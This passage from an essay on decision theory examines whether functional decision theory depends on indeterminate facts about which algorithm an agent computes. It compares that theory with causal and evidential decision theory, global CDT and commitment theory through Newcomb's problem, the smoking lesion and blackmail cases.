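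The players would do better if both followed a fixed rule, such as always favouring a description on which they match. But then the choice of description is no longer arbitrary, and an agent who adopts the rule because it leads to better outcomes is back to using something like pragmatic FDT.

### When vagueness matters

Most words have borderline cases, but these seldom cause trouble. Someone choosing a sun hat for a friend needs to know how much hair he has, but not whether he counts as bald, so she can drop the vague word and use the underlying facts. Vagueness is also harmless when every reasonable way of drawing the line leads to the same act. This happens when a simulation differs from the agent only in details that never affect the agent's choice.

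Indeterminacy is harder to avoid when the vague word is part of the rule someone is trying to follow. In an example Williams adapts from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, and it was a borderline case of promising to vote for her. You now think Fred is the better candidate. Going over your words again won't help, because the rule is to keep promises and it is indeterminate whether you made one.

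FDT is more like the rule about promises than the choice of a hat. The agent knows the physical facts, but under FDT she has to consider whatever depends on her function. If she stopped referring to her function, she would have to say which of the physical facts matter instead. She would then be following EDT if she chose correlation and CDT if she chose causation.

Sometimes an agent can avoid the borderline case. If you have promised the bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, Williams thinks you clearly should bring the spoon. An FDT agent who can choose her partner in a prisoner's dilemma should likewise prefer an exact copy to a borderline one.

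When she can't, much depends on the payoffs. Suppose a series of predictors, like the one in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, runs from a faithful simulation to someone who looks only at nationality, with 99 borderline predictors in between and 100 equally good places to draw the line. An agent who averages over these places has a *w* of 0.99 for the first borderline predictor and 0.01 for the last, so she one-boxes against all 99. If the borderline predictors were instead players in the prisoner's dilemma, she would cooperate with the first 49, be indifferent about the 50th, and defect against the rest.

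An agent who follows Williams's random rule, by contrast, has a 50% chance of one-boxing if she meets the 50th predictor first. If she has already one-boxed against the first 49, she has crossed out 49 of the 100 lines, and the chance is 50 in 51, or about 98%. Williams uses the same reasoning to explain why people who have called a long series of slightly different patches "red" feel pressure to call the next one red too.

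The sudden switch in the prisoner's dilemma is not very troubling for the agent who averages. Cooperating with the 49th player is better by only 0.02, so she would lose almost nothing by drawing the line one place too early. But without weights she can't take an average, and can say only that cooperating with the 49th player is better by 1 on some descriptions and worse by 1 on others.

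## Do other decision theories need the same fact?

The borderline players are a problem only for an agent who needs to know whether they compute her function. Some defenders of FDT reply that every decision theorist needs facts of this kind, so a lack of them would not be a problem for FDT in particular. Demski argues this in his replies under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

### Where do CDT's arrows come from?

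A CDT agent also needs somebody to supply its starting graph, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out. Demski doubts that a causal graph is much easier to learn than FDT's kind. In his example, a robot repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The simulation always does what the robot does, so the robot might well conclude that it controls the simulation long before it works out that the two run on separate computers. Demski thinks that standard methods for finding causes, applied naively to such cases, would tend to produce something like FDT's arrows. He admits that this would be an accident, and so a poor foundation for a theory.

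The robot can correct its mistake, though, by letting a coin toss decide its moves for a few rounds. The simulation will toss its own coin, and their moves will match only about half the time, which gives the robot good evidence that its moves don't cause the simulation's. No such experiment would settle whether the robot and the simulation "really" compute the same function, because people who disagree about that can agree about the result of every round.

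Causal claims can be ambiguous too. For example, the effect of raising someone's total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. But a CDT agent can remove this ambiguity by describing her options in more detail. When the FDT agent in the giving game described her algorithm in more detail, her twin no longer counted as running it. A CDT agent in that game gives nothing however anyone groups the voltages, because her gift has no effect on what she receives.

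CDT has difficulties of its own. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes one for versions based on Pearl's "do". Suppose that random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles can make her take one box, whatever her general way of deciding. Those fluctuations technically count as an intervention on her act. Evaluating one-boxing by supposing an intervention then means supposing something like a muscle spasm, which she doesn't control. This is a reason to formulate CDT carefully, but it doesn't make CDT depend on facts about algorithms.

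Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT relies on impossible suppositions, because it has the agent imagine acting differently while her decision function stays the same. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if she took one box, we imagine that her decision function returns "one-box". Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed, so the agent never has to imagine performing one act under conditions that determine another.

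Demski originally made a more ambitious argument. He wrote that physics is mathematics, so asking what would happen if you moved your hand is ultimately asking what would happen if some mathematical truth were false. CDT would then need counterpossibles as much as FDT does. Another commenter objected that we can describe a physical system by its state and a rule for how the state changes, and then ask what would follow if we suddenly changed the state. That supposes a break in the laws of nature, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed that one has to say more than "physics is math" and withdrew the argument.

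### Do we need the fact to count minds?

Demski says that even without FDT he would need facts about which computations occur, because he uses them in anthropic reasoning (working out who, where or when you might be, given that you exist and see what you see). He also thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are running in it. Anyone who denies that such facts exist can't take a computational view of the mind, and Demski wonders what they would say about consciousness instead.

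Searle and Schweizer have an answer, because both deny that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. If consciousness depends on the biology of brains, for instance, we can count observers by counting brains, and it doesn't matter what a rock computes.

People who do hold a computational view of mind have more reason to accept Demski's point, but a theory of mind may not supply the facts that FDT needs. Chalmers's account could imply that an agent and her brother are both conscious without implying anything about whether she is choosing for him. The predictor's notes or appointment book may represent the agent's function, but nobody thinks they are conscious. If there were no facts about computation at all, computational theories of mind would also lack the facts they need, but FDT would still have no advice to give.

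A CDT agent does need to know something of this kind in one case. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of her, she thinks there is a probability *s* that she is the simulation, and she cares how much the real person wins. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill box B. One-boxing therefore gains *s* × $1,000,000 and loses (1 − *s*) × $1,000, so she should one-box if *s* is above about 0.1%. To choose a value for *s*, she has to decide whether a computer running a model of her would have experiences like hers.

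Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she isn't the simulation. A selfish simulation also wouldn't care about someone else's winnings. Both replies seem right about CDT. They don't change FDT's advice, because that advice was never supposed to depend on whether the simulation is conscious.

### Why EDT can do without it

An EDT agent needs only the probability of the other player's choice given her own. In the twin dilemma, suppose the other player cooperates with probability *a* if the agent cooperates and *b* if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth *a* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She cooperates if *a* − *b* is above 0.001, and it doesn't matter to her why the choices are correlated.

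The giving game, which was awkward for FDT, is easy for her. Both gates receive the same two voltages, so if she knows the wiring, she can work out what each gift she might give would indicate about the other player's gift.

| She gives | The other player gives | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $300 |
| $50 | $50 | $200 |
| nothing | $50 | $250 |

She gives $100. Nobody has to decide whether the middle voltage counts as low or high, or whether matching in eight of nine cases is enough to make the players twins.

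EDT has a different problem with agents who already know what they will do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent one-boxes unless she is already certain that she will two-box. If she is, the probability that box B is full given that she one-boxes is undefined, and she doesn't consider one-boxing. Demski points out that a computer program might be able to prove what it will do, so this could happen. The difficulty resembles the one about counterpossibles, and it would arise even if everyone agreed about which program runs on which machine.

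### What EDT pays for this

The price is that an EDT agent counts correlations that FDT was designed to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how strongly smoking is correlated with the lesion, so suppose that 90% of smokers have it and 10% of other people do. At the cancer rates given earlier, a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 1%, or 89.2%, and anyone else's is 10.8%. With the original payoffs, an EDT agent compares

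$$\text{smoke: } 0.108\times\$1{,}000{,}000+\$1{,}000=\$109{,}000$$

$$\text{refrain: } 0.892\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$892{,}000.$$

The EDT agent refrains from smoking. CDT and FDT agents use the same chance of cancer for both acts, so for them smoking comes out $1,000 ahead. With these payoffs, an EDT agent would refrain even if the lesion were only just over a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers.

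Bentham's Bulldog claims that EDT agents do better than others in this problem because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. That is true only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT in the first place. Suppose instead that half the people in each of two towns have the lesion. Everyone in the first town follows EDT and doesn't smoke, while everyone in the second follows FDT and smokes. Half the people in each town get cancer, so the average payoff is $500,000 in the first and $501,000 in the second. MacAskill says he would want his daughter to adopt EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but one commenter replied that she would either have the gene already or not.

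The best-known defence of EDT here is Ellery Eells's *tickle defence*. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice whether she wants to. Suppose she does, and that 90% of people with this desire have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Her chance of cancer is then 89.2% either way, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent following a version of EDT can smoke for this reason, but they note that she would also two-box in Newcomb's problem. They think EDT's underlying weakness reappears in cases where the defence doesn't help.

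### Does FDT become EDT if it relies on correlation?

Since correlations are much easier to specify than algorithms, a defender of FDT might use them instead. The agent would compare how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm returned "one-box" with how much she would expect if she learned that it returned "two-box". In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog argued that this turns FDT into *updateless EDT*, which recommends whatever act would have looked best at the start of time, before the agent learned anything about her situation.

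In the argument, a gene makes people likely to two-box, and a predictor looks only at the gene. If the agent learned that her algorithm returns "one-box", she would think she probably lacked the gene and that box B was probably full. She would therefore one-box, which FDT is supposed to forbid. For the same reason, she wouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

She could try counting only correlations with the outputs of *other algorithms*. Cancer isn't an algorithm, so this rule would again let her smoke. But in the variant where the lesion itself is harmless, an algorithm causes the harm when it detects the lesion. If the percentages are as before, refraining is again $783,000 better by her new rule, because smoking is evidence that the algorithm detected the lesion.

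The variant works as an objection to this particular repair, because the agent's reasons are the same whether a lesion or a program that detects lesions ruins her health. But the argument assumes that she doesn't already know how she is disposed to choose. Suppose she has a complete physical description of her brain from before she began to deliberate, but hasn't yet worked out what it will do. The description already includes the lesion and anything the checking algorithm did to her. Learning that she will smoke then tells her nothing more about her health, so she smokes.

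A predictor's simulation is different. Even if the agent had complete descriptions of her own starting state and the simulation's, she would still be unsure what either will do, and she would expect them to do the same thing. Yudkowsky's observer was in this position with her two calculators. So the agent may be able to distinguish predictors from lesions without asking what anything computes, by counting a correlation only if it remains when she fully knows how both systems started out. The descriptions would have to date from before the prediction, since a full description of the present would include the contents of box B.

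This is still a form of updateless EDT, but a much more defensible one than the argument suggests. It can also refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is not evidence about whether the house has termites, and it costs the agent $1,000 whenever the house has none. For this reason, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a 2026 forum post, says that the case counts more against updating on the letter than against EDT's use of correlations.

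The method has two weaknesses. First, it requires probabilities for the results of unfinished calculations. Demski thinks *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, is real progress on this. But Demski says it has so far yielded something closer to EDT, which behaves like FDT in some problems and not in others. Second, nobody has a complete description of their own brain. A person can only take account of the desires and habits she notices, so she may still refuse to smoke because of a lesion she can't detect.

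### "I am the kind of agent who chooses A"

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), asks why the agent should suppose anything about a mathematical function. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents choose A, so this supposition might have been true of the agent and, like Kocurek's second reading, avoids counterpossibles.

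The supposition also doesn't specify how she chooses, so it needs no fact about algorithms itself. But she does need to know what else would be different if it were true. In Newcomb's problem, her character causally affects the prediction, so a predictor who studied a different character would have filled box B accordingly. The supposition doesn't settle what happens in the twin dilemma. If one engineer built both players to the same design, we can imagine that she was different because the design was different, in which case her twin would have been different too, or we can imagine a change in her alone, which leaves her twin as it was. A twin who arose by chance on another planet would be unaffected either way, so the supposition can't reproduce FDT's advice about that twin without some further link between the two.

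Schwarz thinks FDT's broader supposition leads to worse results than this narrower one. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. FDT therefore tells him to have children. On the narrower supposition, the father would have been the same even if the son's character had been different, so the son can remain childless and happy. FDT's advice to have children follows only if father and son, decades apart, count as computing the same function on the same input, so this case also depends on the fact MacAskill says is missing.

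Schwarz also asks whether FDT would still return what it actually does in one problem if it returned something different in another. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

### Judging dispositions by what they cause

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suggests keeping CDT but using it to evaluate characters, rules and dispositions as well as acts. On this *global CDT*, the right one of each is the one with the best expected consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though, if others can tell what a person is like or will meet her again, the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates.

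Yudkowsky used a thought experiment that fits this view well. A CDT agent is offered the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, and to not smoking before any cancer develops. She accepts the first offer because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and declines the second because it does nothing for her health. This distinguishes a predictor from a lesion without referring to algorithms.

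Under global CDT, however, one-boxing is the right disposition to have before the prediction, while taking both boxes is still the right act once they are on the table. MacAskill accepts this, and says that the one-boxer acts irrationally because of a disposition that was rational to have. Demski finds this separation between disposition and act unstable, because he thinks the best decision procedure should lead to the best policies, and those to the best acts.

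Demski also notes that we could apply global CDT to "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". If changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, global CDT will recommend the same output as FDT. But then we need to know who else runs the algorithm, so the indeterminacy returns. MacAskill can avoid it by evaluating only things a person has, such as her character and habits. He would then have to drop his claim that the theory covers anything one might evaluate, and accept that an agent has no reason to be disposed to cooperate with an accidental twin.

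### Metaphysics or commitment?

In 2026 the argument moved to what FDT assumes about reality. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* starts with a near-perfect predictor who threatens to release embarrassing information unless you pay $100. He loses a little by making the threat, and he would not have made it if he had predicted you would refuse. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing. The hard case is a newly created AI that faces blackmail before it can commit to anything.

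According to the post, FDT's advice to refuse makes sense in this case only if one of three views is right. The first is that other branches of reality exist, and the AI prevents the blackmail in those by refusing. The second is that refusing changes the past or makes the AI's present situation impossible. The third is that the AI should think it might be an abstract computation, which determines whether the blackmail ever happens in the physical world. The writer is sympathetic to these views and objects only to leaving them unstated. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept any of them as part of their theory. They describe the agent's imagined scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper, and say they are agnostic about what computations are.

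The third view matters most for the indeterminacy objection. The post quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks FDT rests on an outlook in which "I am an algorithm" replaces "I am a physical object". If he is right, MacAskill's objection becomes more serious, because when several algorithms fit an agent's brain equally well, she doesn't know which of them she is, and there may be no answer. The other two views don't avoid the problem. An agent who hopes to prevent blackmail in another branch, or in the past, still needs a reason to think the blackmailer's prediction there depends on what she does here.

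In a comment on the post, Dai said that he had stated his assumptions in 2009. His decision-maker is a program that cares about what happens in other programs and mathematical structures, all of which may exist. He added that this picture works for an agent considering how a coin might have landed, since both outcomes may exist somewhere. It is much harder to believe in worlds where a mathematical truth is false.

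The same writer has proposed *commitment theory*, which tries to avoid the metaphysics. It leaves ordinary decision theory to determine which acts are rational, and studies how an agent should bind her future self. The agent makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If someone later blackmails her, she refuses because she has made herself a person who refuses, though she can admit that paying would be better for her now. Commitment theory is close to global CDT, but it uses a single principle, whereas MacAskill evaluates many separate dispositions. It doesn't help the newly created AI, which has had no time to commit to anything.

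Commitment theory doesn't specify what depends on a commitment, so the agent has to supply her own view. Suppose she is preparing for a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who is making a commitment in another room. If she reasons as CDT recommends, she concludes that her commitment has no effect on her twin's, so she commits to defecting. If she reasons as EDT recommends, she expects her twin to make the same commitment she does, so she commits to cooperating. If she reasons as FDT recommends, she first has to know whether her twin computes the same function.
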